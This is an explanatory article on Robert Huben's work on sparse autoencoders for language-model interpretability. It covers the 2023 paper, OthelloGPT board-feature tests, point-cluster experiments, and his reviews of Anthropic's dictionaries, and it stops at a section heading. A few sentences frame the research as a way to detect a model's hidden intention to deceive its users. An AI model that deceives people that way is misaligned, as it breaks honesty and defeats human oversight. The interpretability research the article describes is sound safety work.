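# Robert Huben on sparse autoencoders and what they can offer AI safety

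## Who Robert Huben is, how sparse autoencoders work, and what the 2023 paper found

Robert Huben is a mathematician and independent AI safety researcher best known for his work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of splitting that activity into pieces a person can understand. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs from the numbers inside it. This matters for safety because a model's internal activity might reveal something its outputs don't show, such as an intention to deceive. Interest in the method grew fast after 2023, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a promising way to separate features that overlap in a model's internal activity.

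Huben started a blog, *From AI to ZI*, around November 2022, and posts on the forum LessWrong as Robert_AIZI. The blog covers AI risk in general, but some posts explain mathematics. *Explaining a Math Magic Trick* (2024) uses functional analysis to show why a popular tweet's derivation of the exponential function works with integrals but fails with derivatives. Huben also wrote *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) with Valerie Morris. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has two main kinds of component: attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately through a bank of neurons. Huben and Morris proved that, for one family of neuron types, attention heads alone can do both jobs. Each neuron is replaced by an attention head that attends only to its own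 position and to one fixed extra token.

Huben is mostly associated with another paper from September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023). The preprint lists him fourth of five and marks the first three, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, as equal contributors. It also acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant that supported him. The 2024 proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, list him first, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so the paper is now known as "Huben et al." This order probably overstates his share of the experiments. In October 2023 he posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which compared the paper with parallel work from the AI company Anthropic, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023). A commenter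 below the post, apparently Huben, says he "wasn't on the training side of the project" and calls his views on design less informed than those of Cunningham, Riggs and Ewart. He demonstrably explained the method and tested what the trained autoencoders had learned.

### Features and why they are hard to recover

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes long lists of numbers for each token. Each list is called an activation, and we can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. The most important activation here is the residual stream, a vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

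Individual neurons are a poor unit for studying a neural network because many of them respond in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that almost all of them are off at any given moment, because otherwise the overlapping directions would constantly interfere with each other.

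In June 2023 Huben published an explainer of the interim research report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge that the project built on. He reduced the programme to two conjectures. The first is that special vectors, called features, correspond to concepts humans can understand, and that every activation is a weighted sum of a few of them, in a way that makes the model's behaviour explainable. In his example, an activation equals 2 × *royal* + 0.5 × *male* + 3 × *young*, which an observer could read as "prince".

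That is two separate claims, because a model might contain directions that match human concepts without those directions being enough to explain what it does.

The second conjecture is needed because the first creates a problem in linear algebra. Suppose the activation has n dimensions and there are h features, with h larger than n. Let the features be the columns of a matrix F. If a is the list of how much of each feature is present, the activation is x = Fa, and interpreting the model means recovering a from x. With more features than dimensions, no method can do this in general, because many different lists a produce the same x. For example, three vectors of length one, f₁, f₂ and f₃, spaced at 120 degrees in a plane, add up to zero, so an activation with one unit of each feature is identical to an activation with no features at all.

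So Huben's second conjecture requires that the amounts in a are never negative and that only a few are above zero at once. If only one feature can be active at a time, the three vectors become three rays from the origin, and any point on a ray determines both the feature and its strength. Huben points out that this works for any number of features in the plane, as long as no two lie on the same line. In the 120-degree arrangement, even two active features can in principle be recovered, because each pair covers its own third of the plane.

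### The autoencoder

The remaining difficulty is that nobody hands the researcher F. All one has is a large pile of activations. The sparse autoencoder is a way of guessing F from the pile, and in the version that Cunningham and colleagues used it consists of two lines:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the activation and M is the dictionary, a matrix whose rows are the learned feature directions, each of length one. The first line measures how far x points along each direction, adds a learned offset b (the bias), and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, c, is a list of feature strengths. The second line multiplies each direction by its strength and sums the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. The dictionary has R times as many features as x has dimensions, where R is the expansion ratio.

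Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small across millions of activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is α times the total feature strength, a penalty that pushes most entries of c to exactly zero. A larger α makes c sparser but the reconstruction worse. Every direction must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking c to match.

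Because M appears in both lines, the same direction both detects a feature and rebuilds it. Researchers call this design tied weights; with untied weights, the two directions may differ. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights because they expected the detecting and defining directions to be the same or nearly so, because tying halves the memory the autoencoder needs, and because it settles which direction to interpret as "the feature". They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on MLP layers, where separate matrices kept more of the features in use.

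Suppose the rows of M are the three vectors at 120 degrees and the biases are zero. The two equations then reconstruct 2f₁ perfectly but not f₁ + f₂. Any two of the vectors have a dot product of −0.5, so for the input 2f₁ the first equation gives 2, −1 and −1 before the ReLU. That makes c = (2, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is exact. The dot product of f₁ + f₂ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with both f₁ and f₂, and −1 with f₃. That makes c = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. Since f₁ + f₂ has length one, the squared error is 0.25.

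This is interference. Each feature's detector also responds to the other feature, which here lowers the detector's output. Only one list with at most two active features, (1, 1, 0), produces this activation, but one matrix multiplication and a ReLU don't recover it. The failure is therefore separate from the ambiguity described earlier.

Interference can also make an absent feature look faintly present. A negative bias helps by keeping a feature at zero until the activation extends some distance along its direction, and in practice Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders always learned negative biases. The sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, also pulls c₁ slightly below its true value. If c₁ could take any value on the input 2f₁, the loss would be (2 − c₁)² + αc₁, which is smallest at c₁ = 2 − α/2 rather than 2. Problems with the L1 penalty later led Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues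 to develop a modified design with a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Recovering the right directions

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested the recipe on artificial data, where they could check whether it found the directions that generated the data. They built 256-dimensional activations from 512 random directions, with about five active at a time. The autoencoder recovered the directions closely over a broad range of α, provided the dictionary was at least as large as the true number of features. The results were less clear on a real language model with 31 million parameters. One of their methods gave an estimate of around 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space, which Huben called alarming in his explainer. To explain the results, he suggested that the conjectures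 could be false, the autoencoders could be too small or undertrained, or the artificial data could lack some property of the real data.

A real model has no list of true features to compare against, so later that June, in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, Huben tested whether separately trained autoencoders agree with each other. He used six dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features, from autoencoders trained on one 128-dimensional MLP layer of a tiny transformer. Cunningham supplied the weights. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, Huben found the closest match in a larger one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

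In earlier work on the project, these scores had formed two clumps, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Huben showed that comparing dictionaries of random vectors produces almost exactly the lower clump. He also found that a feature with a near-perfect match in one larger dictionary usually had one in another. More than 90 per cent of the features in the smallest dictionary recurred, compared with less than 25 per cent in the dictionary of 4,096, although the number of recurring features kept rising as the dictionaries grew.

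He suggested, as speculation, that the recurring features are the "real" ones and the rest are dead units or noise. He could not rule out that some of the non-recurring features are meaningful and that the larger dictionary had failed to find them. He also did not check at this stage whether the recurring features meant anything to a human reader. Agreement between training runs is decent evidence that a direction comes from the data and isn't an accident of training, but it is no evidence that the dictionary is complete, since two autoencoders can easily miss the same feature.

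### The experiments of the 2023 paper

For the September paper, the team switched to Pythia, a family of open language models. They worked mainly with the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters, 512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (410 million parameters, 1,024 dimensions). Training an autoencoder typically took under an hour on a single graphics processor.

The title's claim that the features are highly interpretable rests on an automated score that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 receives five short text fragments on which a feature is strongly active, along with the activation on each token, and writes a description of what activates the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted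 and actual activations. A feature in layer 1 that GPT-4 described as the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which means the description didn't help predict the feature's activations.

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 features per method in each layer of Pythia-70M. They tested the autoencoder's features against the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by two classical techniques. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which data look least like a bell curve. The autoencoder's features scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the last layer their advantage over the alternatives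 was minimal. The team suggested that later features may be more complex, and that they are often better explained by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure doesn't measure, than by the text that triggers them. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't rule out the simpler explanation that the autoencoders worked less well there.

The team reported mixed success on MLP layers, where features can be compared with actual neurons. Many features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to be scored.

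Two findings from the appendices matter more for Huben's later questions than the main comparison does. First, dictionaries with fewer features than the activation has dimensions scored about as well per feature as large ones. These dictionaries are too small to hold all the features that superposition implies, so a dictionary can have a good average score while missing most of the features. Second, when the team varied α, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no kink in the curve to mark a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, though they wanted many more experiments before saying so firmly. If they were right, there may be no definite list of a model's features.

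The next experiment tested whether features do any work inside the model. It used the indirect-object task, in which a text introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. If Alice and Bob are out shopping and Alice hands over a snack, the next word should be "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on such a sentence and on a variant with a different name in place of Bob. They then edited the residual stream in the first run so that selected features took the strengths they had in the second:

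x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here c̄ⱼ is feature j's strength on the variant sentence, cⱼ is its strength on the original, and the sum covers only the selected features. An automated search ordered the features by how much each helped to move the model's predictions towards those for the variant. In layer 11, a given shift took fewer and smaller edits with autoencoder features than with PCA components. A dictionary the team trained with α = 0 showed no such benefit, so the sparsity contributed to it. But the sparser the dictionary, the further the predictions stayed from the target even after many edits, because sparse dictionaries rebuild activations less accurately. These results cover one well-studied behaviour, averaged over 50 examples, and the team said that more work would have to show whether they generalised.

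The team's main example of a single feature was one for apostrophes. Most of its activations, especially the strong ones, fall on apostrophes. When the team removed it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of "s" dropped most, as expected if the feature helps the model continue "let'" or a possessive. They found it by choosing a sentence with an apostrophe and checking which features were most active there. It ranked third, behind a feature that mostly reads one unusually large dimension of the residual stream and a feature for apostrophes after a capital O, as in "O'Brien".

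It does not cover all apostrophes, either. Separate features respond to those in "I'll" and in "don't". It is hard to tell from such examples whether the model draws these distinctions or the autoencoder imposes them. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues later studied how general features split as dictionaries grow, for instance "math" into "algebra" and "geometry". They found the splitting unreliable because a narrow feature can absorb cases that the general one should cover.

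The team also traced causes backwards through the layers. They started with a last-layer feature that predicts a closing parenthesis, switched off features in the previous layer one at a time, and recorded which removals weakened the parenthesis feature most. Repeating this step produced a small tree of interpretable causes. They also tried to find the same connections directly from the model's weights, without running text through it, but found nothing meaningful.

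The dictionaries miss some of the information the model uses. When the team replaced the layer-2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, rose from 25 to 40. That is a large increase from replacing the activations at a single layer.

The paper ends with the hope of achieving enumerative safety, which its authors call an ambitious dream. The idea comes from earlier work on superposition. It is to explain a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. They presented their own techniques as only a step in that direction. Making the list complete is the hard part, and if it lacks the one feature involved in deception, the guarantee fails, however readable the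 other entries are. Interpretability scores can't reveal such a gap because they measure only features already in the dictionary, and the jump in perplexity shows that something is missing but not what. Two years later, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* traced the shortage of evidence that these interpretations are valid to the same cause, the lack of a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses.

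## Testing sparse autoencoders where the right features are known: Othello boards and point clusters

A board game like Othello provides a ground truth that ordinary text lacks, because the list of moves determines what is on every square. In March 2024 Huben used this to test whether a sparse autoencoder finds features that he had named in advance. He reported the result in his title as "only 9/180 board state features". Two days later he corrected the number to 33, after training on earlier layers and with untied weights. The title still has the old number, and papers that cite the report repeat it.

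### OthelloGPT and the called-shot features

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

OthelloGPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in randomly generated Othello games. Each move is one token, and the input never includes the board. Researchers still found the board state in the model's activations by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read one chosen fact from a network's activations. Here each square has its own probe with one direction per possible state, and the probe predicts the state whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation.

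The accuracy of the probes depends on how the states of a square are defined. Probes for "empty", "black" and "white" were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, noticed that the model plays both sides, and got much better results with "empty", "own" and "enemy", defined relative to the player whose turn it is. Later probes of this kind had error rates as low as 0.5 per cent.

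Huben calls each pairing of a square with a state a called-shot feature, meaning one that the researcher names before looking at what the autoencoder has learned. There are 64 × 3 = 192 of them. The four central squares already hold discs when the game starts, and Huben's probes performed poorly on them, so he dropped their 12 features and kept 180. He reasoned that if an autoencoder found these features, that would be some evidence that the method also finds the ones that matter for safety. If it missed them, researchers would at least have a test case for improving the method.

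### The experiment of March 2024

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT, with 25 million parameters, eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. He used 640,000 games, and his model was wrong about legal moves 5 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues had used 20 million games to train the original, which was wrong 0.01 per cent of the time. Huben then trained probes on his model's residual stream after layer 6. Their error rate was 10 per cent, much worse than the best published probes but far better than guessing.

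To compare probes with single autoencoder features, Huben needed one score for each state of each square. A probe gives the three states scores a, b and c, but adding the same amount to all three doesn't change its prediction, so only the differences between them matter. He therefore scored the first state as a − ½(b + c), and likewise for the others. He measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All 180 probe scores had an AUROC above 0.9, so he used 0.9 as the threshold for the autoencoder's features too, though he admitted that the number was partly arbitrary.

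The autoencoder followed the 2023 design, with tied weights and 1,024 features. Its reconstruction left 17 per cent of the variance unexplained. About 122 features, or 12 per cent, were active at a time. That is not very sparse, but Huben pointed out that even a perfect breakdown of the board would need 64 active features, one for each square.

Nine features passed the threshold, and all nine detected empty squares. The best feature for an occupied square scored 0.86 and was for a corner. The best for an occupied square away from the corners scored 0.828. Whether a square is empty and who owns a corner are the easiest facts about a board, because a square is empty if nobody has played on it and a corner disc can never change colour. The autoencoder had no good feature for the owner of a square when ownership depended on the history of captures.

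Huben then trained the autoencoder ten times on the same games, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The successful features kept falling on the ring of squares around the centre and on the corners, so the gaps were not due to chance in a single run. A few corner features now met the threshold for telling own discs from enemy ones. He suggested that the inner squares are prominent because players can use them from the start of the game, but he did not test this.

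Several features scored well as detectors of legal moves, as one might expect from a model whose task is to predict them. But when Huben plotted the activations, several of these features turned out to detect empty squares. A move is legal only on an empty square, so a feature for emptiness also scores fairly well on legality.

One feature was easy to understand even though it did not work as a detector for any single square. It fired strongly when squares F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when the neighbouring squares E2 to E6 were all white. Huben found this astonishing. He could not say how many other features were like it, because he found Othello boards hard to read by eye and had to test his guesses one at a time with a program.

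### From 9 to 33

Huben first improved the result by switching to layer 3, where he found up to 30 features above the threshold. Untying the weights helped slightly more, mainly in layers 2 to 4, and raised the count to 33. Nearly all of the layer-3 features were for squares in the ring around the centre or along the edge of the board. The ring between those two has 20 squares, which account for 60 of the 180 features he was looking for, but he found only one feature there, and untying the weights did not fill this gap.

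Both numbers in "33 of 180" are slightly unreliable. The 180 comes from probes on layer 6, and Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, found that probes become more accurate with depth. Fewer than 180 facts may therefore have been readable at layer 3, in which case the autoencoder did somewhat better than the fraction suggests. The 33 is slightly too high. Andrew Quaisley's *Research Report* (2024), a follow-up that uses Huben's code, points out that Huben counted two features separately even when both detected the same state of the same square. Quaisley's own run of the standard method found features for 29 distinct square states, or 35 by Huben's way of counting.

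Quaisley also tried other ways of making the features sparse. With no sparsity penalty, the autoencoder found one called shot, so most of the success in finding them comes from the penalty. The best alternative keeps the k strongest features on each input and shrinks the rest almost to zero. It found 45 called shots, a quarter of the total. A stricter version that sets the rest exactly to zero found 34. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork and treats the results as leads for further study, but they suggest that Huben's low count was partly due to his training method.

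### Whether the autoencoder should have found them

Joseph Bloom, who had released a set of open autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small a month earlier, raised the most basic objection. He argued that researchers do not get to choose a model's concepts. A probe can read a fact from the activations even if the model does not use that fact as a unit of its computation, and nobody understood OthelloGPT's algorithm well enough to identify its units. Huben agreed and replied that this was what interested him. He said a model might contain one set of concepts that people understand and another that is alien to them, and an autoencoder might find many readable features while missing the concepts people understand. He asked what would follow if that happened in an advanced AI system that people were trying to interpret.

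Later work makes it less likely that the probes merely happen to pick up the board features. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained probes on layer 5 that were right 99.4 per cent of the time. After they deleted the directions those probes used, new probes trained on what was left were right 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among three states. So the model has no second linear copy of the board. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that editing the board representation changes the model's predictions. Still, a model can use information about every square without treating single squares as its basic units.

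Bloom also argued that the sparsity penalty favours combinations, even if the model stores each square separately. Suppose k squares hold white discs, and the model represents each at strength 1 with its own unit vector, all perpendicular. An autoencoder with one feature per square has a total strength of k, so its penalty is αk. An autoencoder with a single feature for the whole group needs a strength of only √k, because the sum of k perpendicular unit vectors has length √k, so its penalty is α√k. Both rebuild the activation perfectly. For a column of five white discs, the penalty is 5α with separate features and about 2.2α with a single feature.

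The saving justifies a dictionary entry only if the combination is common, as it is in Othello because captures produce long lines of one colour. After talking to Logan Riggs, one commenter concluded that changing the training method might not help much, but changing the data might help a lot.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described later in 2024, could remove single-square features in a similar way. When the feature for the white column fires, its direction already includes the part that means "F3 is white". A separate feature for F3 can then stay at zero, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

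Huben's measure penalizes such a feature heavily. Suppose the feature never fires wrongly but stays at zero in a fraction s of the cases where F3 is white. Those cases tie with the ones where F3 isn't white, so the AUROC is (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2. To score above 0.9, the feature has to fire in more than four-fifths of the cases where F3 is white. Huben's count therefore can't distinguish a square that the autoencoder doesn't represent from one that it splits among several features.

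Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two measures that do separate these. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the original OthelloGPT and as many on a chess model, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 features. The first measure, coverage, takes the best single feature for each combination of square and disc colour and averages their F1 scores. A feature's F1 score is high only if it is usually right when it fires and rarely fails to fire when it should. The second, board reconstruction, uses every feature that is right about a square at least 95 per cent of the time when it fires, and marks the square if any of them fires.

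| Trained on Othello | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A coverage of 0.52 is poor, since even a feature that is always on would have an F1 score of 0.4 for a state that holds a quarter of the time. Huben was right that single features mostly don't match single squares. But the reconstruction score of 0.95 means that the dictionary still contains most of the board, spread over many features, as Bloom had predicted. Karvonen and colleagues needed 1,000 games with known boards to learn which features were reliable about which squares, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such a dictionary on a model they don't understand.

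Quaisley had guessed that autoencoders would work better on chess than on Othello because the rules of chess allow more positions. The best coverage on the chess model was 0.48. The two games' scores aren't strictly comparable, since chess has twelve kinds of piece and most of them are rare on any given square, but they don't support the guess.

In the Berkeley study by Du and colleagues, features also tend to respond to groups of tiles. The team looked for features of tile stability, meaning that no later move can flip the disc. In one run, the highest AUROC was 0.95, for a corner in layer 2, and only four of the feature-tile pairs they list exceed 0.9. The same feature often appears on several tiles in a row along one edge. They conclude that autoencoders give more disentangled insights than probes. This conclusion rests largely on comparing maps of the board, and for tile colour they counted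 features with an AUROC above 0.7, so it does not contradict Huben's much stricter count.

### Whether better training would help

Other commenters blamed the training. Huben's model made 500 times as many errors as the original, and one commenter suspected that his autoencoders were badly undertrained and suggested using 10 or 100 times more data. Huben thought the features might be clearer and easier to find in a better model. But the probes had found the features in his model, so the autoencoders' failure to match them was still a shortcoming. He also asked whether large language models would be trained well enough for the method if it needed a well-trained model.

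A group in Nanda's stream of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had meanwhile run nearly the same experiment on the original model. They tried several dictionary sizes and penalties at layer 6 and got "extremely similar results". They reported this only in a comment, so there are no numbers to check, but it is good evidence that Huben's weak model was not the main cause.

The design and training of the autoencoder matter more. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types on layer 5 of OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 features, roughly 200 of them active at a time. They trained three of the eight themselves on 300 million tokens, whereas Huben trained his on about 21 million. The F1 score for board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across the eight types. A linear probe on the same layer was about 99.4 per cent accurate. Accuracy and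 F1 are different measures, but the probe remained a very strong baseline after more than two years of new autoencoder designs.

Cao and colleagues also used the features to detect illegal moves, which doesn't require naming the features. They measured how far the activation shifts from one turn to the next and flagged unusual changes in that distance. This detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best autoencoder. A probe they trained on labelled examples of legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 on its own test set.

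Bloom asked how well the model plays when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, which Huben had not tested. Without that result, it's hard to say how much of the information the model uses was in his dictionary.

### Whether one example is enough

Huben explained in the comments that he was trying to prove that, even if a model contains features people can understand and autoencoders find interpretable features in it, they may not have found *those* features. One counterexample is enough to prove this, provided that both conditions hold in it and the autoencoders still fail to find the model's features.

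The first premise holds because the model contains the board features and uses them. The second is less secure because Huben could interpret only a small part of his dictionary, but the column feature and the nine detectors of empty squares are real examples. Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "find" means. If it means one feature for each concept, the autoencoder clearly failed, finding only 9, 33 or 45 out of 180. If assembling a concept from several features also counts, the reconstruction score of 0.95 nearly overturns the example. The first meaning fits the hope of enumerative safety better, because a person reading through a list of features has no labelled boards to help assemble them. In that sense, I think this one example is enough to support the inference.

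Huben accepted that one example can't show how often autoencoders miss important features in other models. He called the result an "n=1 demonstration" and softened the bolded claims in his abstract after Bloom called them overclaiming. He also hoped nobody would read the report as a reason to give up on sparse autoencoders.

Some researchers now think that known features are the wrong test. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. On that view, Huben's experiment succeeded in finding the column of white discs. But people can only notice that a feature is missing if they already know about it, and a method that fails to capture three-quarters of the known features as single features has probably missed many unknown ones too.

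### Point clusters

Huben again tested autoencoders where the right features were known in a study that LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page dates to 28 October 2024. He worried that the interpretability of autoencoder features might be an illusion, and wanted a setting where anyone could see whether the features were right. He generated points in a plane that fell into visible clusters, and asked whether an autoencoder would learn one feature for each cluster.

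A direction in the plane can only separate one side from the other, so it can't pick out a cluster in the middle. Huben therefore described each point p by its closeness to 100 fixed "anchor" points a₁, a₂ and so on, drawn from the same data:

embed(p)ᵢ = exp(−d(aᵢ, p)² / (2σ²V))

Here d is the ordinary distance, V is the variance of the anchors, and σ sets how far each anchor's influence reaches. An entry is close to 1 if the point lies next to that anchor and close to 0 if it is far away. Points in the same cluster therefore have large values in the same entries, so a single direction can detect the cluster. The autoencoder had as many features as clusters and could use only one feature per point, so the active feature served as the cluster label.

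He built four data sets. A typical run was almost perfect on "basic blobs", which has 5 round clusters, and "random blobs", which has 10 ovals. On "blob grid", which has 18 clusters in a grid, the autoencoder got several clusters mostly right and confused others. "Lollipops" has three round clusters, two of them with thin stems attached. The autoencoder separated the heads from the stems but cut them in the wrong place. Training used 1,000 points and took less than ten seconds on a laptop, though as few as 50 points could be enough for basic blobs.

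Huben raised σ and used 1,000 anchors instead of 100, which improved the clusters considerably but left many stray points with the wrong label. The weights that detect a feature were hard to read, with positive values all over the plane, but the weights that rebuild it were concentrated inside the right cluster. So he tried assigning each point to the feature whose rebuilding weights best matched its embedding, and this corrected the stray labels. With all three changes, the results were good even on blob grid. In a later edit, he added that a small penalty on the size of the weights, together with dropping a normalisation step, made the detecting weights readable as well.

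Clustering points is a much easier problem than Othello. Only one feature is active at a time, so features don't interfere with each other, and Huben gave the autoencoder the correct number of clusters. When he tried to find that number from the reconstruction error, he succeeded on basic blobs and failed on the other three datasets. He had not yet compared the method with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, and he said the embedding alone might explain the results.

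## Huben's two reviews of Anthropic's sparse autoencoders

Huben reviewed Anthropic's work on language models in October 2023 and June 2024, both times without known answers to check against. In the first review, he mostly compared methods. By the second, Anthropic had applied its method to a commercial model, and Huben asked whether anyone could rely on the resulting features for safety.

### Two versions of one method

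Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's first results in early October 2023, a few weeks after Huben's team released its paper. The two teams used the same basic design and kind of loss. Huben listed their differences in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The encoder detects features, and the decoder rebuilds the activation.

| | Huben's team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Activations studied | Residual stream | MLP layer |
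| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Custom model |
| Layers | 6 or 24 | 1 |
| Dimensions of the activations | 512 or 1,024 | 512 |
| Parameters outside the word embeddings | 19 million or 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
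| Features that stop firing | Left alone | Resampled |

Huben called the two projects "a form of replication". Both followed the interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, but he believed each team was pleasantly surprised to learn of the other's work. The teams found readable features in different models and in different parts of a model. Anthropic used MLP activations that had just passed through a ReLU, so they were never negative, whereas Huben's team used the residual stream, where values can have either sign. A method that depended on a quirk of one could easily have failed on the other. Logan Riggs, from Huben's team, had also got the method to work on the output of attention heads.

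This is good evidence that the method reliably finds features people can interpret, but weaker evidence that they are the model's own features, because both teams relied partly on the same automated interpretability score. Bricken and colleagues tried that score on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, and its features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of the random transformer's features fired on only one token, which made them very easy to describe. Scoring by hand, however, favoured the trained model.

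The last row of the table matters because a feature that never fires gets no training signal and stays useless. Four times during training, Anthropic's team checked for features that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They reset each one to respond, weakly at first, to an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. They also found that more training data made features look sharper. Huben's team had done no resampling and had used 1/800 as much data, which may partly explain why so many of its MLP features never activated.

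### The argument over tied weights

A commenter asked whether the weights should be tied. Huben thought the available measures of interpretability were too crude to decide this, but he leaned towards tying the weights because of what happens when a researcher removes a feature.

Suppose a feature has direction X and fires at strength 5 on an activation A. The reconstruction of A is 5X plus some other features. Removing the feature leaves A − 5X. When A − 5X goes through the autoencoder, the feature's strength is exactly 0, because X has length one and subtracting 5X lowers the dot product with X by 5. The reconstruction loses 5X, just as the activation did, and any other change comes from interference.

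With untied weights, the feature has a detecting direction X and a rebuilding direction Y. Subtracting 5X still brings the feature to 0, but the reconstruction now loses 5Y, so the two changes differ by 5X − 5Y. This error can be large. Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's results on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two directions. At that similarity, if both directions have length one, the error has length 5, the same as the vector the researcher subtracted. Subtracting 5Y instead leaves the feature half on, because it lowers the dot product with X by only 2.5.

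Aidan Ewart, one of Huben's co-authors, gave a counter-argument in the same thread. He said Cunningham liked tied weights because a model's own MLP layer would probably read a feature with a simple dot product. Ewart wasn't convinced, because untied weights let a detector subtract one feature from another, which removes noise when the two features never occur together but have overlapping directions.

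For example, let f₁ and f₂ be two such directions, each of length one, with a dot product of 0.5. On the activation 2f₂, a tied detector for f₁ outputs 1 although f₁ is absent. A bias of −1 corrects this to 0, but it also lowers the output on 2f₁ from the correct value of 2 to 1. The untied detector 2(f₁ − f₂) outputs 2 on 2f₁ and −2 on 2f₂, which the ReLU turns into 0. It also outputs 0 on f₁ + f₂, where f₁ is present, so it works only if the features are mutually exclusive.

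The evidence favours Ewart. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in three of their autoencoder's features, which responded to different kinds of base64 text (data written as ordinary characters). The features had similar rebuilding directions, but their detecting directions were further apart. The mismatch that bothered Huben also arises only if the edited activation goes through the autoencoder a second time. Anthropic's team tested a feature's effect by subtracting it along its rebuilding direction and running the rest of the language model, which doesn't require a second pass. Five months later, untying the weights slightly improved Huben's own Othello result.

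### The second review

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. Huben responded two weeks later with *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*.

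Huben thought it was great that the method worked on a production-scale model and that people could use the features to change its behaviour. He especially liked a feature for errors in code, which fires on bugs in several programming languages but not on typos in English prose. When Anthropic's team forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced it to a negative value on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have produced without the bug.

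The autoencoder's design had hardly changed in eight months, apart from its size. Anthropic doesn't publish the dimension of Sonnet's residual stream, but Huben was fairly confident that it was at most 30,000. His own team had mostly used an expansion ratio of 2, while that estimate makes Anthropic's at least 33 for the smallest dictionary and more than 1,100 for the largest.

### What the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to

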